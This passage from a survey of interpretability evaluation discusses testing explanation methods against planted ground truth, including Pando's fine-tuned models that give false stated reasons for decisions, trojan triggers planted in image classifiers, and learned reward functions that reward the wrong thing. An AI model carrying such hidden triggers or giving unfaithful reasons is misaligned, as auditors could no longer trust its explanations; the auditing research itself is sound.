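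Its logical reply is stronger. Developers usually present an explanation method as suitable for a whole class of networks, so a failure on any network in that class refutes the claim, however artificial the network is. Passing the test on one network doesn't prove that the method works for the whole class. Nor does a failure on a colour counter show whether the method will also fail on a medical image classifier.

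Lee and colleagues argue that only synthetic models can guarantee agreement between the data, the model and the expected behaviour. They also point out that interactions and conflicts occur in real applications, and they supply trained networks for comparison. For cancellation, the gradient methods did better on trained networks than on hand-built ones, possibly because training spreads a conflict over several neurons and leaves some gradient intact. For interactions, they did worse on trained networks. But Lee and colleagues score the trained networks against the rule built into the hand-built ones. The Rashomon objection therefore applies again, and some of the difference may come from what the trained networks learned.

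The objection to the choice of definition would remain even if hand-set weights were perfectly realistic. Lee and colleagues defend their zero baseline as a common and neutral version of the baseline that most explanation methods need in some form. That justifies the baseline but not the order in which they remove the features. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key may conflict with what a method is designed to highlight. With a hand-built function, a tester can avoid this conflict by calculating what each definition requires and checking each program against its own definition. In the salary example, a Shapley program should return 4 and 3, and an occlusion program should return 6 and 5. Any other result would be a computational error. The choice between the two definitions would depend on what the user wants to know.

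## The view that a rule should be planted in a trained model

Suppose an experimenter wants a language model to recommend a car only if it gets at most 32 miles to the gallon. No sensible buyer would follow this rule, so nobody can guess it from general knowledge. The experimenter fine-tunes an existing model (continues its training) on thousands of car descriptions paired with the answers the rule gives, then checks on new descriptions that the model follows the rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule then tries to work it out from a few of the model's decisions and the scores from an explanation method, and the explanation is useful if the scores help them do so.

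The first half of this procedure repeats the argument from accuracy for a network with ordinary trained weights. The second half is new, and it means the tester no longer has to decide whether the correct scores for two interacting features are 6 and 1 or 4 and 3. Either pair will do if it leads someone to the rule. But the result then depends on who reads the scores, and a faithful explanation can fail because the reader misunderstands it.

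Researchers have to check that a model follows a rule before using that rule to test explanations. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates why with rules written into the prompt. For example, a prompt might tell the model to classify a medical note as urgent if it contains the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. A model with 421 million parameters followed such rules 0% of the time in one test setting and 7% in the other, although it did best of all the models on a standard language benchmark. An explanation that treated "saffron" as unimportant would usually have been right about that model. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules 85 to 96% of the time overall, but when a rule required two code words together, one of the larger models followed it 98% of the time in one setting and 40% in the other.

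### Bird parts and planted triggers

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) was one of two designs from 2023 that led up to this approach. It measured what trained networks relied on, without planting a rule. Hesse and colleagues generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They measured a part's importance by removing it and recording the drop in the network's score for the species. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later did much the same with their cartoon birds.

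Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all of them were weak at ranking the parts by measured importance. The task may be partly responsible, because its 50 species are a random sample of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few species differ in only one part. When any one part is removed, the other four still identify the species at least 85% of the time on average. In those cases an ideal classifier would stay certain, and the true ranking would depend on small differences in its score.

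The other design planted trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any picture with a smiley-face patch as a bullfrog. The patch worked on 96% of new pictures. They then ran 16 attribution methods on pictures with planted patches and correlated each heatmap with the patch's true location. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which ignores the network.

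Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation and feature permutation did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten methods did not.

An earlier version of this comparison used the average absolute difference between the heatmap and the true mask, and included a blank map as a second baseline. Most methods usually beat the edge detector on that measure, but only occlusion consistently beat the blank map. The blank map is hard to beat because the patch covers only 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about 8%. A heatmap beats it only if the scores inside the patch add up to more than the absolute scores outside, so the average score has to be more than 11 times as high inside as outside. A person could still find the patch easily using a heatmap that falls short of this ratio.

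Casper and colleagues also have a practical objection to attribution methods, which need a picture that contains the trigger. An auditor who has such pictures might find the fault just by looking at how the network handles them. Their main experiment therefore used nine tools that generate pictures from the network itself. A thousand participants tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, they succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

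### How Pando works

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in language models by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters. Each copy makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violates a policy.

A car has ten fields. Five have two possible values: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition (new or used). The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price. The values don't follow the real car market, so a 2014 Toyota may have 544 horsepower and do 35 miles to the gallon. This makes it hard for a model to use one field as a stand-in for another.

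Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A tree of depth 2 might split cars first by whether they are used and then by whether they have more than 350 horsepower. This gives four groups, each labeled yes or no. A tree of depth 4 gives sixteen groups. The cut-offs for numeric fields lie near the median, and between 40% and 60% of cars are labeled yes.

Zhong and colleagues also controlled the reasons the models output for their decisions. They trained a third of the models on decisions alone, a third to add a true reason, such as "yes, because the car is used", and the rest to add a false reason based on a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. The decisions of this last group still follow the real rule.

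Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models, each with its own tree, for every combination of scenario, depth and type of reason. They trained the models on about 1,000 sentence templates and tested them on a format that did not appear in training. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on 2,000 new cases, and trained replacements for the roughly one in ten that failed.

A model can reach 95% accuracy without learning the whole tree. At depth 4, each group contains about 6% of cars, so a model could get most of one group wrong and still pass. The scoring allows for this because both answer keys describe the model rather than the data. Predictions count as correct if they match the model's decisions. A field counts as relevant if random changes to it, with the other fields fixed, alter the model's decision more than 1% of the time.

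The test has four steps:

1. Zhong and colleagues generate 100 inputs and reveal the model's decisions on ten of them, chosen at random.
2. They run one explanation tool on the same ten inputs.
3. GPT-5.1 receives the ten decisions and the tool's output, and writes down a rule in plain language.
4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 inputs.

Only the tool's output differs between methods. The first score is the share of the 90 decisions that the written rule predicts correctly. The second, field F1, compares the fields named in the rule with the relevant ones.

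The test works only if the rules are in the model's weights. If they were in the prompt, as with "saffron", a tool could succeed by picking up the text of the rule without revealing anything about a learned policy.

### How much internal access can add

An agent may already find the rule from the ten decisions alone (the examples-only baseline) or by asking the model for its reasons. A tester who ignores these possibilities can credit an internal tool with a discovery that didn't need it. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add.

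Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on X. Write Acc for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the listed information about the model. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

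The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right side, suppose a predictor puts the probability of a yes at p. It does best by giving the more likely answer, which is correct with probability ½ + |p − ½|. So W cannot raise accuracy by more than the average amount it moves p. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a shift in probability is at most the square root of half the information that caused it. Averaging over all cases gives the limit.

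For example, suppose D and V leave the probability of a yes at 0.5, and W moves it to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The mutual information is 0.37 (in natural-logarithm units), so the limit is √(0.37/2) = 0.43, just above the actual gain.

If W adds no information about Y, the limit is zero, but this applies to perfect predictors. A real agent doesn't extract everything from ten examples, so a tool can help it by pointing out a pattern already in them. An agent given a useful explanation must therefore beat one given only the examples, but doing so doesn't prove that the tool's contribution came from inside the model.

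### Results

The plain gradient method measures how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" responds to each word or piece of a word. It then adds up the sizes of these gradients across the words in each field.

Relevance patching changes how the gradient is computed. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it as a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the activity of one component from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This is slow for a large model with many components. An older shortcut, attribution patching, estimates each effect as

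(activity in the second run − activity in the first run) · gradient

Relevance patching keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers, and halves the credit where two signals multiply. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 sentences in which a model must identify who received an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Pando uses the modified backward pass to score the input words.

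The other tools describe a model's internal activity. A logit lens translates the activity in intermediate layers into predictions of the next word. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into features, each with a short text description. Circuit tracing links such features into chains from input to output.

The table gives percentages averaged over the three scenarios and four depths. Field F1 is for the models trained without reasons.

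| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no reasons | Field F1, no reasons | Accuracy, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 65.7 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing (examples only) | 75.0 | 61.6 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
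| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Without reasons, relevance patching improved accuracy by 4.7 points over examples alone, and the gradient improved it by 2.9. The other three internal tools did not help. The 90% confidence intervals extend a little over two points either way, so the interval for examples alone overlaps with the gradient's but not with relevance patching's. The differences are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because every agent saw the same models and the same ten inputs. The gradient's lead was also similar for all three types of reason, between 2.6 and 2.9 points.

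Asking the models for their reasons was the best method when they gave true reasons, but worse than ignoring them when they gave false ones. To get a reason, Zhong and colleagues started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens (words or pieces of words). That is often too short to state a condition on three or four fields, so allowing longer answers might have improved the results for the truthful models even further.

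For the models trained only on decisions, asking for reasons raised accuracy by 1.4 points and field F1 by 4.1. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so these gains may be due to chance. These models often gave no reason, or one with little connection to their rule.

Explanations mattered most when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than examples alone, both for models without reasons and for models with false reasons. The gaps narrowed as the number of examples grew to 50.

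### Why the gain is larger for naming fields

Relevance patching raised field F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. The difference becomes clearer with depth.

| Depth | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, gradient | Accuracy, examples only | F1, relevance patching | F1, gradient | F1, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 75.5 |
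| 3 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 34.0 |

At depth 4, the agent with relevance patching scored 22.7 points higher on field F1 and 3.6 points higher on accuracy than the agent with only examples. It named 46% of the relevant fields, just under two of the four, and 81% of the fields it named were correct. The examples-only agent named 28% of the relevant fields, about one of the four, and half of those it named were correct.

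Two correct fields out of four are real progress, but they don't determine the decision. They narrow a car to four of the sixteen groups, and the answers in those four groups usually differ. Even with unlimited examples, the best guess from two fields would be right only about two thirds of the time.

An agent that knew all four fields and every cut-off would still have too few examples. Ten random cars fall into fewer than eight of the sixteen groups on average, so a new car belongs to a group with no example about 52% of the time. If the agent tossed a coin for those cars, it would be right about 74% of the time overall. At this depth, a better list of fields can do little to raise the accuracy score. Copying the decision on the most similar of the ten cars gives 59.0%, slightly better than the agent with gradients.

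Another difficulty is that a high score for a field does not show where its cut-off lies, as in the bandit. One model's rule for cars used only miles per gallon. Of the ten cars, the model rejected the six that did at least 35 miles per gallon and accepted the four that did 30 or less, so any cut-off between these values fits. The agent chose 32 and predicted 97% of the other decisions correctly. Each whole number of miles per gallon accounts for about 2% of cars, so the agent's cut-off was probably off by one or two miles per gallon.

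The scores for individual cars in this example are less reassuring. For one rejected car, miles per gallon scored 43.1 and horsepower came second at 17.0. But for one accepted car the top three fields were price, horsepower and year, and for another, miles per gallon wasn't among the top four. Averaged over all ten cars, miles per gallon was clearly first, at 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower. A person who saw only one explanation might have concluded that the model relied on price.

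In one depth-3 example, the reader made a mistake even though the scores were good. The rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and these three fields had the highest average scores. But GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only drivetrain and colour, which predicted 75% of the decisions correctly. The prompt included an instruction to start with a simple rule and add conditions only if needed.

### What the scores respond to

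To find out why most of the internal tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores without an agent to interpret them. For 80 car models and the five fields with two possible values, they measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, how much more came from the field's value, and how much more came from whether the model's rule used the field.

| Method | Which field | Field's value | Used by the rule |
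|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, rare features favoured | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An auditor needs the last column to be high. If a tool gives the car's condition a high score regardless of the rule, the score shows only that the text mentions condition. The sparse autoencoder that favours rare features comes close to this. It returned an average of 110 feature descriptions mentioning condition when the rule ignored that field and 123 when the rule used it. For colour, it returned none in either case. With relevance patching, the average score for condition rose from 2.5 when the rule ignored it to 9.0 when the rule used it.

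Zhong and colleagues also calculated the area under the ROC curve for each of the ten fields, which here is the chance that a field scores higher in a model that uses it than in a model that doesn't. The area averaged 0.90 for relevance patching and 0.85 for gradients. For sparse autoencoders it was about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

An auditor's task is harder than these comparisons between models suggest, because an auditor has only one model and must compare its fields with each other. The average gradient score for price was 45.6 when the rule did not use price, while the score for colour was only 25.8 when the rule used colour. This may be partly because the method adds up the scores of all the tokens in a field, so longer fields can score higher. With relevance patching, every used field averaged higher than every unused one, but the lowest used field (seats, 7.7) was only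 slightly above the highest unused field (price, 7.3). This small margin fits the agents' mistakes on deeper trees.

One possible reason the other tools failed is that their developers built the sparse autoencoders and the circuit tracer for the original Gemma model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents things. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training data to limit such changes, but the tools still did no better than examples only. The decomposition also depends on how one turns a tool's output into a score for each field. For the sparse autoencoders, this meant searching the feature descriptions for mentions of the field, so a relevant feature with a poor description could have contributed nothing.

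### A tree search with no internal access

Zhong and colleagues included a baseline that uses neither a language model nor any internal information. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and takes a vote among the remaining trees for each new input.

| Method | Accuracy, no reasons | Accuracy, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons | Field F1, no reasons |
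|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Tree search | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |

The tree search saw the same ten decisions as the examples-only agent and predicted 77.1% of the rest correctly, 2.1 points more than the agent, so GPT-5.1 was not making full use of the examples. Gradients beat the tree search by less than a point without reasons and did slightly worse than it with either true or false reasons. Relevance patching beat the tree search by about three points without reasons and with true reasons, but by only 0.2 points with false reasons.

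But the tree search has an advantage that few auditors would have, because it assumes that the rule is a tree of depth 1 to 4. GPT-5.1 was asked only for a simple rule. A real model's policy might not be a tree, and a search through the wrong kind of rule could do badly.

The evidence that information from inside the model helps is therefore stronger for identifying fields than for predicting decisions. Relevance patching beat the tree search by 10.4 points on field F1 without reasons and by 4.9 with false reasons, even though the tree search knew the form of the rule. The variance decomposition supports this, because it doesn't depend on how well GPT-5.1 interprets anything. Information from inside the model has only a small and uncertain benefit over a good analysis of the examples for predicting decisions.

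The two approaches should work well together, since attributions suggest which fields to consider and a search can fit the cut-offs, and there is some evidence that they do. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve the method for about 25 hours. One of its successful ideas was to take the fields with the highest attributions, search for the cut-offs that best fit the ten examples, and give the resulting one-field rules to GPT-5.1 as suggestions. The agent's final version, which also used relevance patching and the model's stated reasons, raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7% and field F1 from 80.1 to 85.0, though the accuracy gain is within the margin of error. More than 45 of the 78 versions it tried, including several with sparse autoencoders and attention weights, brought no improvement.

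### Limits of the design

Each field in Pando has its own words, so adding up the scores of those words gives a sensible score for the field. In a description of a car, "leather" belongs only to the interior. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind real behaviour may be hidden, spread out or expressed only indirectly. For example, a model might treat people differently according to how educated they sound. No particular word carries that feature, so a list of word scores may not reveal it.

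They also point out that their models are small, that the rules are synthetic, and that accuracy reflects the agent's skill as well as the quality of the tool. For the gradient methods, GPT-5.1's prompt included a note that fields with higher scores were more likely to belong to the rule. A ranked list of ten fields is much easier to use than a circuit trace, which could run to about 200,000 tokens even after filtering. Fine-tuning also has side effects. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the released car models had become worse at ordinary conversation.

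Limiting the auditor to ten random inputs is probably the most artificial restriction. An auditor who can query a model freely can change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes, which is how Zhong and colleagues obtained their list of relevant fields. This requires no access to the model's internals, and trying a range of values in a numeric field would also find its cut-off. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their own inputs as a next step. Until someone tests that, Pando's results apply mainly to audits in which queries are expensive or the auditor has only a fixed record of past decisions.

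Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative despite these limits, because a method that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is convincing for methods meant to show which inputs drove a decision, but less so for sparse autoencoders, whose main attraction is that they might find concepts that the input doesn't name. Pando contains no such concepts, so these tools could be better suited to a real audit, even if it is harder overall.

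## What an explanation of an agent should explain

A self-driving car comes to a junction where both roads lead to its destination and are equally long. It follows a road sign and turns right. The sign determined the turn but made no difference to the length of the trip. A saliency map should therefore highlight the sign if it is meant to explain the car's choice, but not if it is meant to explain how well the car did.

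*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), which extends the same authors' *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, uses this example. It distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcomes it achieves and predictions of those outcomes. If the agent also had to learn what counts as a reward, the learned reward function is a fourth thing to explain. The field has no agreed way of dividing up what to explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, found no consensus among earlier surveys, and proposed another division, into explanations of a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action.

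### One gridworld, three sets of scores

In one of their examples, an agent moves on a small grid. Square 1 is at (1, 1), and square 2 is to its right at (2, 1). Square 3, square 4 and the goal are stacked above square 2, in that order. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is and still gets the −1. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability and follows the best policy, which is to move East from square 1 and North from the other squares. Its total reward, called the return, is 6 from square 1 and 7 from square 2.

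Half of the routes skip square 1, so the agent makes one seventh of its moves from square 1 and two sevenths from each of the other three squares.

To find out how much a coordinate contributes to performance in square 1, Beechey and colleagues hide it whenever the agent is in that square. The agent then acts as it does on average in all the squares that match what it can still see. If it sees neither coordinate, it goes East with probability 1/7 and otherwise walks North into the wall. It needs seven attempts on average to reach square 2, so its expected return is 7 − 7 = 0. If it sees only that y is 1, it could be in square 1 or in square 2, which is twice as common. It goes East with probability 1/3, needs three attempts and expects a return of 4. If it sees that x is 1, it must be in square 1 and gets the full return of 6. The Shapley values are

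φₓ = ½ · [(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4

φᵧ = ½ · [(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2

The same method can explain either the probability of the best action or the value function's estimate of the return from each square. The table gives the results for squares 1 and 2.

| What the scores explain | Square 1, x | Square 1, y | Square 2, x | Square 2, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best action | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
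| Prediction of the value function | −1.19 | −0.52 | 0.31 | −1.02 |
| Performance | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

In square 1, both coordinates lower the predicted return because they reveal that the agent is far from the goal. They also raise the actual return, because an agent that observes its position stops walking into the wall. In square 2, seeing only y lowers the actual return, because the agent may mistake it for square 1 and try to go East.

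In square 1, x matters eight times as much as y for the choice of action but only twice as much for performance. Seeing y raises the probability of going East only from 1/7 to 1/3, but this reduces the expected number of attempts from seven to three.

A value function therefore can't explain an agent's performance, even though it predicts that performance. It predicts how well the agent will do when it sees every feature, and hiding a feature from the value function doesn't change what the agent does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates this with a grid in which North is the best move from every square. The lower squares have a value of 8 and the upper ones 9, so learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction from 8.5 to 8, and the vertical coordinate, y, gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would go North whether or not it knew y, so y contributes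 nothing to its performance.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays well against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero for every position. Scores for the value function are therefore zero for all nine squares, like the blank heatmap of the safe arm in the bandit. But in the position the paper examines, the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block. Scores for performance correctly highlight those two marks.

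These scores depend on how we assume the agent acts when it can't see a feature. In the road-sign example, the car meets two signs, one showing "right, 10 miles" and the other "left, 2 miles". If the car follows the arrow, and we assume it would pick a road at random without seeing one, the direction scores 0.5 for the right turn and the distance scores 0. When the direction is hidden, Beechey and colleagues instead use the car's average behaviour at signs showing 10 miles, which is always to turn right. The direction and the distance then score 0.25 each, even if the car ignores distance. The same choice gave body mass index credit in a model that didn't use it. They prefer their version because filling in features independently can produce states that never occur, such as a sign showing "right, 2 miles".

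The scores are also easy to misread. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's x-coordinate contributed less to its performance than its y-coordinate. They reasoned, plausibly, that a taxi given only x is more likely to try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, and that x contributed more. Their reasoning had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

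Averaging a feature's scores over an agent's experience can remove the information in them. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and for predictions, every feature's average score is exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. In the gridworld, x has a prediction score of −1.19 in square 1, and its positive scores in the other squares cancel this out. To rank features over the whole task, a tester therefore has to average the absolute values of the scores or use the scores for performance, which need not cancel.

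Exact Shapley values can't be wrong about the quantity they define, so the gridworld results are better understood as reference answers than as a successful test of a method. The largest task for which the 2025 paper calculates them is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, though it estimates the returns by sampling. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same three targets and looks for approximations that need less computation. Small grids with exact answers would be a good place to check those approximations.

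### Known answers about the choice of action

The best-known test of saliency on agents plants a clue in the picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the agent's output changes. If u is the vector of scores that the network gives to the possible actions, and u′ is the same vector after blurring, the saliency of the patch is

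S = ½ · ‖u − u′‖²

They calculate a separate map for the value estimate, and the two often highlight different parts of the screen.

To check their method, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three games. One pixel lit up to show the action that a strong expert agent would most likely take. They trained one group of agents on these frames to copy the expert. A control group got the same training with random hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games and showed the first group attending to the hints.

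They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48% chose the agent trained with useful hint pixels and 35% chose the control agent. With the maps, 26% chose the hint-trained agent and 58% chose the control agent. Two thirds of the students then correctly named the hint pixels as the hint-trained agent's main source of information.

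The control agents make this a much better test than checking whether a heatmap looks sensible. But they also show that an agent can play well without useful hints, so good play doesn't prove that the other agents relied on theirs. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their watermark test by randomising the labels, which left the original picture uninformative. In the Atari frames, the ball and paddle still predict the expert's action, and some maps highlighted the ball as well as the hints. A tester could find out whether a trained agent relies on the hints by lighting up the wrong hint pixel and recording how often the agent follows it. That would also show how an explanation should divide credit between the hints and the game objects in frames where the agent uses both.

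*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) takes its known answer from the task. In Red-Fetch-Green, a red agent in a room of 8 by 8 tiles has to pick up a green object and avoid a blue and a yellow one. The trained agent always succeeded. The paper counts the red agent and the green object as important and the empty tiles as unimportant. It leaves out the walls and the two distractors because their influence was uncertain. The table shows the average amount of saliency in each region over 10,000 states, and the area under the ROC curve.

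| Method | Agent and green object | Empty tiles | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 84.8 | 0.991 |
| Blurring | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.8 | 232.1 | 0.900 |
| SARFA | 58.4 | 42.2 | 0.895 |
| Plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.1 | 365.0 | 0.686 |
| Plain gradient, retrained agent | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

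The last row is for a different network. Xing and colleagues trained it to imitate the original agent while penalising gradients wherever the original agent's blurring map fell below a tenth of its maximum. Its high score shows that this training worked, but it does not measure how well gradients explain the original agent.

Guided backpropagation scored highest of the methods applied to the original agent, even though its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. It probably did well because the answer key leaves out the distractors and the walls, so a method could score almost perfectly by highlighting every visible object, whether or not the agent used it. SmoothGrad's score has the same weakness because Xing and colleagues applied it to guided backpropagation rather than to plain gradients.

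It deliberately left out the distractors, since an agent may need to steer around them. But the most interesting question about this agent is whether a saliency map distinguishes the green object from the blue one. One could answer it by moving or removing each object and recording whether the agent's action changes, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with the parts of cartoon birds.

### Features that matter to one action

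Blurring measures the change in all the action scores together, so it can highlight a feature that has little to do with the chosen action. Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to prevent this. For each feature, it compares the agent's estimated return for every action before and after removing the feature. A softmax gives each action a share, and Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share. D measures how much the shares of the remaining actions change relative to one another (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes). The saliency is

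S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose an agent values actions a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, and picks a. Action a's share of the total value is 0.67. The table shows three features that an agent might lose.

| Effect of removing the feature | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all three values by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers only a, by 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Raises only b, by 3 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

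The method handles the first two cases well. A queen that makes every move more valuable gets no credit for any particular move, although the plain change in value would be large. The third case resembles a pawn in one of Puri and colleagues' chess positions. Removing the pawn would improve a rival move, and they argue that the pawn should not be salient. In the example, however, K reduces the score so little that this feature still scores slightly higher than the one that supports a directly.

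Whether such a feature should score low is also debatable, because without it the agent would have chosen b. In the bandit, a low x₁ similarly leads the agent to the safe arm by making the risky arm worthless. The pawn is irrelevant to what makes the chosen move good, but relevant to why the agent preferred that move to the rival. Anyone building a testbed has to specify which of these the answer key describes.

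Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA on 100 chess puzzles, for which three strong players marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. SARFA agreed with these players better than two earlier methods did. Puri and colleagues also gave puzzles to forty skilled players, who solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% without any map, and 41% with maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA's maps helped people solve puzzles, but the three players' markings are human judgements about chess, so agreement with them shows that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful to the program that chose the moves.

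### Reward functions that learned a different rule

Sometimes an agent's designer can't write down the reward and instead trains a network to predict it. An auditor may then want to know what the network rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) studies this in a gridworld with a known true reward. Each observation is a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it.

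They trained a network on moves made by an expert agent. Its input is a pair of images, s before the move and s′ after it. Since the agent covers the goal on arrival, the environment's code looks for the goal in s:

- True rule: give 1 if the agent in s′ covers a block that was a goal in s, and 0 otherwise.

The network's gradients were much larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s. A network that followed the true rule would need both images, so Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned something else:

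- Suspected rule: give 0 if any goal block is visible in s′, and 1 otherwise.

Both rules give the same reward for every ordinary move in this environment, because the only goal disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it. To tell them apart, Michaud and colleagues constructed moves that could not normally occur.

| Hand-made move | True rule | Suspected rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
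| No goal block anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Negative |

The first two results match the suspected rule. The third fits neither rule exactly and suggests that the network subtracts reward for the goal blocks it sees.

As with the bandit's learned cut-off, the gradient map would have been wrongly marked incorrect if the answer key had come from the environment's code. But the gradient showed only which image mattered, so the researchers still had to guess a rule and test it. Michaud and colleagues likewise recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them.

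They next placed the network in an environment with goals in both corners. It now gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, instead of the true rewards of 1 and 0. Yet agents trained on these outputs earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the true rule, because reaching a goal still gave the highest output. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned rule would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, since the network would reward an agent for touching it.

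The same gap between outputs and behaviour appeared in Atari games. In Seaquest, the most salient region for a reward network was the displayed score, which changes in the same frame as the reward. In Breakout, where the score changes one step later, the saliency map mainly highlighted the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the network's predictions became much noisier, as the saliency map had suggested. But an agent trained on those predictions scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the figures were 712 and 1,746. Removing the most salient feature therefore did not make the learned reward perform worse relative to the true reward.

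A reward function's output can change in ways that don't affect the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by 10 is one example. Another is to add a term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

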